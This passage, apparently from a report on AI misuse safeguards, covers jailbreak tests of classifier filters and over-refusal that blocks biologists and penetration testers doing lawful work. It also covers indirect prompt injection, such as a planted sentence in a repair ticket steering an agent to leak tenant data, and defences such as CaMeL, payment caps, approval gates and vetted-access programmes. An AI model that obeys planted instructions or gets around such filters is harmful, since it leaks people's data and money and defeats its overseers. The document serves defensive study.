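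Independence also matters when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketched an illustrative model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting a detailed answer at all ten steps of a ten-step project would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model fails if a single method of getting past the filter, called a universal jailbreak, works at every step. Anthropic's tests concentrate on finding one.

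### Anthropic's published tests

For the 2025 paper, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody found a method that got it to answer all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

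Anthropic then built a usable version, limited to chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused an extra 0.38%, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Its refusal rate was acceptable, but it was tested only against automated attacks. The impressive results from thousands of hours of human attacks were for the prototype.

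The successor paper closed much of this gap by having people attack each new design. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions, and a bypass counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
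| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is smaller. The system that uses the least compute refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it.

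The improvement in security is less certain than the table suggests, because the counts are tiny. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious bypasses, and chance alone would yield one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards over time. Paid volunteers had found no universal jailbreaks for the design that used a small classifier followed by a larger one, but experts working outside the reward programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. For the final system, the paper reports no universal jailbreak after about 1,700 hours of attempts.

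### Filters on current models

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes Fable as open to everyone because of its strong security and biology filters, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply for access. Comparing the two shows how much work is lost to the filters. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) pointed out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line with tasks unrelated to security, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to security filters.

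Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports that Fable 5.1's security filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Without the additional filters, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, and it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt made such answers less common.

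OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once, which isn't possible by changing the threshold alone.

Some published classifier scores are a poor guide to performance on live traffic. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that reasons from a written policy, so a company can change the rules without retraining it. OpenAI reported F1 scores of 82.9% on one set of labelled examples and about 79% on another. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Test sets contain far more harmful text than ordinary traffic does, so a much smaller share of flags would be correct in use. OpenAI also notes that the classifier can be slow and costly, and that one trained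 on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

Testers have also defeated the filters on recent models. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined Fable 5 when the model launched in June 2026. SC Media reported that within a few hours the institute got past the filters for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it could make the model take several harmful steps in a row, but it did not complete a long attack. The institute cautioned that it had little time and was adapting its methods, so these times do not measure the filters' strength.

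Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from finding. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for over two weeks. The company then trained a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not cover other techniques. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding more often. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, so by its account the extra false blocks on lawful programmers are meant to stop something an attacker could do with another model.

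Handing a request over to a fallback model can itself be a weak point. In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, paddo noted, every successful break ran on the fallback model. The attacker then gets only the weaker model's abilities, which limits the damage, but the fallback model also needs effective safeguards.

### The complaint from biologists and security defenders

The people these filters hinder most are often working to prevent the same dangers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that sent users to a weaker model was "sometimes comically" broad, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained.

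Anthropic replies that the realistic alternative was to hold the model back for everyone. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that a broad filter let people in other fields use Fable weeks or months earlier, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and cut biology handovers by about 85%. Students and doctors gained most. Fable still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

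Security defenders have a similar grievance. Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which Fable 5's filters should always block.
- High-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission), which they should also block.
- Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, where they allow many requests but still block a large fraction.
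- Benign work, such as debugging and analysing logs, which they block only by mistake.

Anthropic agrees that penetration testing is part of a defender's daily work. It blocks these requests because their legitimacy depends on who is asking and with whose permission, and the classifier can't determine either from the text. Anthropic has since relaxed some of these restrictions. For example, Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code.

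Anthropic's error figures count a false positive only when a filter stops something it was not meant to stop. If a penetration tester's lawful request falls in the high-risk group and is blocked, the block is not counted, because the filter worked as designed. A falling false-positive rate therefore means fewer mistaken blocks for users like the student with the snake venom, but may not mean fewer for the tester. Anthropic addresses this by verifying the identity of professionals like the tester and giving them looser filters.

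## Limiting what AI agents can do

When a filter on a chatbot misses a harmful request, the user still has to act on the answer. An agent carries out the step itself, so a missed request can lead to a payment or a deleted file within seconds. Text filters are also poorly suited to judging actions. For example, an instruction to pay a plumber €380 reads the same whether the account number belongs to the plumber or to a thief.

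A letting agency might use an AI agent to read tenants' repair tickets, pay tradespeople and email landlords. The tickets are a danger because anyone can submit one, even if the agency's staff are honest and its account is valid.

### How an outsider misdirects an agent

An outsider files a ticket about a leaking tap and adds a sentence addressed to the agent. If the agent treats the sentence as an order, it may send the outsider another tenant's details. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, because the order comes from material the agent reads, not from its user. Emails and web pages can also carry such orders, and a web page can hide them in text that human visitors don't see.

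*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. A specially written email could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw in 2025.

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and recent models are much better at this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 attack scenarios ten times against coding agents. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models when the automatic checks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were on. With those checks off, 0.09% succeeded on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of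 the attacks succeeded with its own automatic review on and 19.03% with it off.

These figures make the Claude models look somewhat more resistant than they are, because the testers tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the newer ones. Chhabra and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded about half the time against eight defences. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 0.09% chance of working, someone who sends a thousand tickets has about a 59% chance that at least one works. A careful deployer therefore assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and limits what can happen when it does.

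### Permissions, caps and isolation

The simplest limit is to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. The letting agency's agent has to read tickets and pay known tradespeople, but it doesn't need to export the tenant list or add new payees. If it lacks the tools to do those things, a planted instruction to do them will fail even if the model tries to follow it.

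People often give agents more permission than they mean to. Claude Code can ask before it runs a command, and users can write rules that let chosen commands run without asking. In June 2026, Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and a large share of these rules covered Python or a similar interpreter. A rule like that comes close to allowing everything, even though it looks specific, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can.

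Caps limit the damage an agent can do with a tool it is permitted to use. A cap on payments has to cover the running total as well as each payment. In simulations reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that split one payment into small pieces always succeeded when the total was not limited and never succeeded when it was. A cap on the rate, such as ten payments an hour, also gives staff time to notice a problem.

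Some of an AI agent's actions should wait for human approval because they can't be reversed. An organization can restore an overwritten spreadsheet from a backup, but it may never recover a bank transfer. It could let the agent edit spreadsheets freely and hold any payment above a certain size until an employee approves it.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files and a short list of network addresses it can reach. If a planted instruction makes the agent run a harmful program, the program can't reach the rest of the agency's computers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. The letting agency's agent also has to reach the bank and the mail server to do its job, and a thief would want to use those two connections, so payments and emails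 need other controls.

### Separating instructions from data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a proposal by Willison from 2023 to split the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program listing the tool calls to make. It never reads the tickets, emails or web pages involved.
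2. Ordinary software runs the program. Where a step requires understanding untrusted text, a second, quarantined model reads the text and returns a value, such as a name or an amount. This model has no tools.
3. The software tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the tags.
4. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

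Suppose a manager asks the agent to email the plumber a summary of today's tickets. The plan is to fetch the tickets, summarise them and send the summary. If one ticket contains an outsider's instruction to send the tenant list to a stranger, the planning model never reads it, so the plan doesn't include that step. The outsider can still corrupt the summary, or supply a false address if the plan takes the plumber's address from a ticket. The tag check is meant to catch the false address, because it came from an untrusted source.

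Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original evaluation found CaMeL much more secure than defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30%.

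An independent rerun found a larger drawback. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with two models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori.

| System | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, tag checks off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, tag checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori (three models) | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |

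The completion rates are rough because there were only 16 tasks, but they drop when the checks are on because many ordinary jobs require acting on outside information. An agent asked to pay the bill in a file has to take the amount and account number from that file, and a strict policy blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. Randori's planner can declare, before it reads any outside data, that a particular piece of that data may be used this way. Randori completed fewer tasks without this option.

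Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this attack, because the user had let the file determine the payment. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program can change a variable only when a bank balance is low. If the variable is unchanged, it reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL still tags it as public. The researchers avoid these leaks with an interpreter whose security properties they proved by computer.

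Another gap is that protecting each agent separately doesn't automatically protect a group of agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent fetched data from a database agent and passed it to a third agent that sent messages. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The coordinator put the outside data into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and carried out an instruction planted in the data. The failure was rare. Across their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel.

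Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to write its plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. An outsider couldn't add steps to the plan but could fake what was on the screen to steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the plan. Tag policies help less here, since a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting an account.

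Software can also check an entire written plan before any step runs. Schneider's monitor couldn't enforce rules about what must eventually happen because it had no information about the future, but a plan provides some. Nikolaou and colleagues use the rule that an agent handling security alerts must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Their software explores the possible paths through the plan, rejects the plan if any path leaves a ticket open, and sends that path to the planning model so that it can repair the plan. The software treats loops as if they could stop at any point, so it also rejects some safe plans.

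### Three rules for an email and payments assistant

Ray's assistant for email and payments does much the same work as the letting agency's agent. A gate, which is software that checks each proposed action before it happens, has to enforce three rules on it:

- Never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list.
- Never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap.
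- Send nothing after the user has withdrawn permission.

To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a running daily total for each recipient. It allows a transfer v only if S + v ≤ c, where S is the total so far and c is the cap. With a cap of €400 and €350 already paid to the plumber, it allows a transfer of €50 but blocks one of €60. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could change the date could start a new total. Because the cap applies to each recipient separately, a thief with ten accounts could receive €4,000 in a day unless the agency also caps all payments together.

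The rule about withdrawn permission is even easier. Once the user withdraws permission, the gate records this and blocks everything the assistant tries to send.

Software can enforce part of the personal-data rule exactly, by checking whether the recipient is on the list. But it can't use a lookup to determine whether an email contains personal data. For example, "The tenant in flat 4 starts chemotherapy on Monday" contains no name, phone number or date of birth, but it discloses health information about an identifiable person. So the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, usually another model, to decide that.

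Ray's theorem covers gates that must decide before each irreversible action. It counts a rule P as enforceable if a gate can stop every breach without ever interfering with a run that obeys the rule. For any rule that at least one run can obey:

P is enforceable ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

As in Schneider's theorem, a safety property is a rule for which every violation can be identified at a definite point in the history. Good(P) is the set of histories that haven't yet broken the rule. RA[T; Π] is the class of such sets that the gate's machinery can recognise using a limited number of stored values, counters such as the running totals, and a fixed list, Π, of yes-or-no questions to which it always gets the right answer. One half of the proof is a construction in which the gate runs the recogniser alongside the agent and refuses exactly those steps that would take the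 history out of Good(P).

All three rules meet the condition if Π includes the question "does this email contain personal data?" The theorem's guarantee then depends on correct answers to that question, which no real judge can ensure. Checking the other two rules requires only stored facts and arithmetic.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, some ordinary and some malicious. When Ray set the thresholds to keep misses to 5%, every judge blocked every instruction, including the ordinary ones. In a test of 11 judges, adding a short reassuring phrase to the text they saw raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them.

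In live runs with a small agent, a gate with a strict judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 attempts, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A gate with a more lenient judge blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the improvement was not statistically clear. A few attacks succeeded only when a gate was running, because a blocked agent tries something else. The judges in the live runs were small models, and stronger ones should make fewer mistakes.

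### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The letting agency could replace the question about personal data with a stricter rule that software can check: once the agent has opened the tenant file, it may email only approved recipients. To apply this rule, the gate needs a record of the agent's earlier actions.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for such rules, which they call policies on paths. Each rule is a function with four inputs:

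π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, P is the list of steps it has taken, s* is its proposed next step, and Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which other agents have opened confidential files. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule.

The main example is a database read followed by an outside email. Either step alone is harmless, but together they may leak data. Ordinary permissions depend only on who the agent is and what type of action it proposes, so an agent with permission to do both can always do one after the other. Under the proposed rule, the gate records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. If that data rated 8 on a scale of 10, a later attempt to send anything outside scores 0.8, and a step that sends nothing outside scores 0.

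The state of the whole organisation matters when agents together break a rule that none of them breaks alone. In a bank, an agent that advises on a confidential deal might hand a task to an agent on the trading side. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the handoff can carry confidential information across a barrier that the law or the bank's rules require. A gate that checks only one agent's history cannot detect this.

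Rules on paths are cruder than CaMeL's tags in that, once the agent has opened the tenant file, the gate treats every email to an outside address as suspect, even one that contains nothing from the file. CaMeL could let that email through because its tags follow the data, but it requires the whole agent to run inside its special software.

The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, but the product's scores only indicate severity, and nobody has checked them against real violations. The gate may also block a step that scores low on every rule, because the proposal combines the scores into 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), the chance that the step breaks at least one rule if the rules are independent. Ten scores of 0.1, for example, combine to about 0.65. An agent that can write and run code might also bypass the gate by contacting the mail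 server directly, so Kaptein and colleagues recommend a sandbox to prevent this.

### Human approval

An agent that prepares a landlord's quarterly report has good reasons to read the database and then email someone outside the business. If a rule blocks this, the agent can ask a person for approval. Many products require approval before every consequential step, but this works poorly.

One problem with asking users to approve an agent's actions is the number of prompts. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably safe, so Anthropic tested whether people notice the dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more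 prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no real files at stake, which may have made them careless. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

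People also approve steps they can't assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. A prompt typically shows a command but not its effect. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a set-up script, for example, approves everything in the script. Even the script may not contain the information a reviewer needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may be elsewhere, such as in an earlier step.

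An attacker can exploit this by making each step look harmless. An employee who approves an email to an accountant may not know that the agent opened the tenant file ten minutes earlier, or that the accountant's address came from a ticket. Kaptein and colleagues add that the violation may already have happened by the time anyone is asked for approval.

They conclude that approval works when a rule determines when to ask and what to show. The employee would then get one question a day instead of a hundred, with the tenant file and the origin of the address displayed beside the email. Kolluri and colleagues built a similar agent that uses tags like CaMeL's and asks a person only when the policy can't clear a step. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier design with the same protections, partly because people could approve data instead of actions. If a trusted colleague emails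 a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and the agent can do all ten.

That experiment counted how often the agent would have to ask, and it assumed the person would say yes. It did not test whether people make better decisions when they get fewer questions. Approving a whole email is a larger decision than approving one payment, because anyone who overlooks a planted sentence in the email approves that sentence too.

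Two other studies suggest that the choice of rule matters a great deal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own standing rules for what an agent could do and when it had to ask. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond their task, but the agent carried out more of these actions than it did under ordinary prompting. Of the 148 that went ahead, users had personally approved 133. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated tired users and a rule that prompted them only about amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the rule allowed without a prompt. The study assumed the level of fatigue, but a rule that prompts users about the wrong things will fail even with an alert reviewer.

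In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no product that adjusted its questions to the risk of each action. In August, Anthropic made something close to this the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. A classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking about each step. The classifier is a fallible judge of the kind Ray describes. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

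Requiring the user to approve an agent's actions does not protect against a user who means harm. When the user is a fraudster, someone else, such as the bank that receives the payment order or the company that provides access to the agent, has to decide whether to allow the action.

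## Deciding who gets access

Trusted access means giving people wider use of a model's abilities after checking their identity and purpose. Carter and Butchello (2026) call this "managed access" in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. After these checks, a company can sometimes allow a request that it would otherwise have to block. For example, Fable's filters stop a penetration tester doing lawful work. If the tester can show a registered business, a professional certificate and a signed contract, the client is much more likely to have agreed to the attack.

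Trusted access differs from a price tier because paying isn't enough to get it. OpenAI tells customers that neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees a place in Daybreak. It also differs from a staged release, in which a company gives a model to a few users first and to everyone later, because the check on a penetration tester continues for as long as the service runs. Nor is it a licence, which a government issues and which people must have to do the licensed activity legally. Trusted access is a private arrangement in which the company sets the conditions and decides who meets them.

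Vetting helps because it lowers the share of malicious people among those asking. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask a model for a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in) means harm, and vetting admits 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. About 1 in 1,600 of those admitted then means harm. By the break-even rule for filters, blocking the public's exploit requests is worthwhile if missing a malicious request does more than 99 times as much damage as blocking an honest one. For the vetted group, a miss would have to do almost 1,600 times as much. The 5% is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because an impostor who gets in looks like any other approved user.

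### From application to withdrawal

Suppose the tester's small firm applies for permission to use Claude to attack its clients' systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, requires the firm to give its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

The firm then has to prove that it does security testing professionally. A recognised testing accreditation is enough on its own. A firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The firm also describes what its team does and how it will use Claude.

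If Anthropic approves a firm, its model will answer more of the firm's requests. Approved testers may develop exploits for authorised tests, but extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious aim remain forbidden, and the biology filters stay on. OpenAI illustrates its model's default behaviour with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 declines, offers help with detecting and fixing the flaw, or points the user to the trusted access programme.

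In return, the firm accepts closer monitoring. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, though it exempts some organisations. By default, a person may review exchanges that Anthropic's automatic checks flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. Its contract makes a false answer on the application form a material breach, and customers must also tell OpenAI if their answers stop being true.

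### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By August, many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported, and OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three.

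| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming that flaws are real |
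| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Everyday biology, such as planning experiments |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations, after further review | Advanced biology on stronger models |

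At OpenAI, a user's permissions depend on the model as well as the tier. An individual with Blue approval gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but still faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Users need separate approval, on top of Red, for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised security model. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in all three of its tiers and varies the permitted work instead. It reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government, so approval for that tier is close to a licence.

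Mythos started under much tighter restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April only about 40 organisations had access to the first version, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. The group, called Project Glasswing, had about 50 participants at launch according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), and the June expansion added power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still describes the model's users as vetted organisations, but the verification programme also admits individuals, such as people who hunt for bugs for rewards. Anthropic keeps Mythos exchanges for 30 days by default.

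The rules for biology put more weight on institutions. OpenAI's programme for its general-purpose models, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is open only to organisations. They must have a research purpose that fits their mission, channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. An earlier scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gave selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocked help with weapons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the company monitors Discovery more strictly than Research because Discovery has a less thorough entry check, even though it offers weaker models. Anthropic also runs a verification programme for life scientists.

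OpenAI and Anthropic describe their entry checks in detail, but these programme documents don't include the current number of participants or a count of impostors who got through. It is therefore unclear from them whether the checks admit closer to 5% or 50% of malicious applicants.

### Know your customer

The law has long required banks to make similar checks, known as "know your customer". Before opening an account, a bank verifies the customer's identity and, for a company, usually finds out who owns it. The bank also works out what the customer will normally use the account for, looks for transactions that don't fit, and reports suspicious ones to the authorities. Regulators can fine a bank that neglects these duties.

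*Know Your Scientist* (2026) applies the same structure to AI models for biology. The first tier verifies a researcher's identity and makes an institution accountable for them. The next two screen the model's output and look for patterns in the researcher's activity. The argument for combining identity checks with monitoring is that identity checks can't detect a researcher who drifts into misuse, and monitoring can't establish who was responsible unless identities are verified. The proposal relies on checks that universities and companies already make when they hire scientists and review the safety of experiments.

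The analogy with banking is weaker once the customer has access. Software can compare a payment's amount and recipient with earlier payments, but a request to a model is free text. A bank can also sometimes freeze or recover money, while a developer can't take back an exploit its model has provided. The initial check is therefore more important for AI, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists validating know-your-customer information among the "wicked problems", open-ended problems that technical fixes alone can't settle.

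Cloud firms that rent out computing power can also check customers' identities. When someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the cloud host may be the only company able to ask who they are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers. The firms would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

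The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place. Even in force, the rule would have had large gaps, because it covered only foreign customers and a host can't learn what customers run by verifying their names.

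### Customers of customers

A developer can verify the company that buys access to its model and still know nothing about the people who use that company's product. The Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) reviewed the policies of six developers and found that none had adopted the think tank's earlier recommendations for such products. For example, Snapchat's My AI ran on an OpenAI model, but users reported harmful answers to Snapchat, and OpenAI didn't require deployers to pass those reports on to it. All six offered filtering tools, but only Microsoft reviewed and approved customers before letting them weaken its monitoring for abuse.

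The trusted access programmes of 2026 have much stricter terms. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access or building it into anything their own customers use. Security vendors can apply to a separate partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that this programme lets them use the models in products and services for their customers.

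Anthropic's terms depend on how much control the final customer gets. A security firm can apply to run a managed service, in which its own staff operate Claude and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Each service or product needs its own approval and a company officer's sign-off. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Users of some outside platforms that run on Claude can apply for wider access directly to Anthropic, through its verification portal.

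These terms cover only the special programmes. They would not have stopped the studio behind the fake dating apps, because it needed no special access to defraud its customers.

### A stolen account and a researcher with no employer

Vetting a user makes their account more valuable to steal. If a thief takes over a vetted security researcher's account, the documents behind it are still genuine, and the thief gets looser filters than an ordinary user would. The developer's best protection is to make the login hard to copy.

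OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key containing a login secret that can't be copied to another device. A thief who tricks a user into revealing a password still can't log in. Anthropic makes organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the ShinyHunters affiliates who used one victim's key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new one at least twice. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys even in its lowest tier. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

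Anthropic relies partly on applicants' own statements that they have these controls. A thief who controls the researcher's computer could also wait for the researcher to log in and then use the open session. Protection then depends on someone noticing unusual requests. OpenAI's contract makes the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, and biology customers must report a suspected compromise within 24 hours. That gives customers a reason to keep watch, but it helps only after they notice a compromise.

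Skilled people without an institution can get only some kinds of access. A self-taught bug hunter can get Anthropic's Defense Access with a passport, a selfie and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI's Blue tier is also open to individuals. Neither company lets individuals apply for its penetration-testing tier, however skilled they are, and an independent biologist can't apply to OpenAI's biology programmes.

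The bug hunter might also be malicious. An identity check may not reveal this, because a real passport only proves who someone is and a first-time offender has no record to find. The check can still deter misuse, because it ties later activity to a name. Requiring applicants to belong to an institution makes an application harder to fake, though a well-funded group could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. The Russian campaign that set up a fake research centre had already made a similar effort to spread propaganda.

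The companies' own mistakes affect both kinds of applicant. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected Blue users' access and told them to apply again. In an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic wrote that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

### Unequal access, borders and identity data

The companies that run these programmes influence who can compete in the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power because rival firms now depend on AI companies for their best tools. A small firm without the right certificates may lose work to one that has them.

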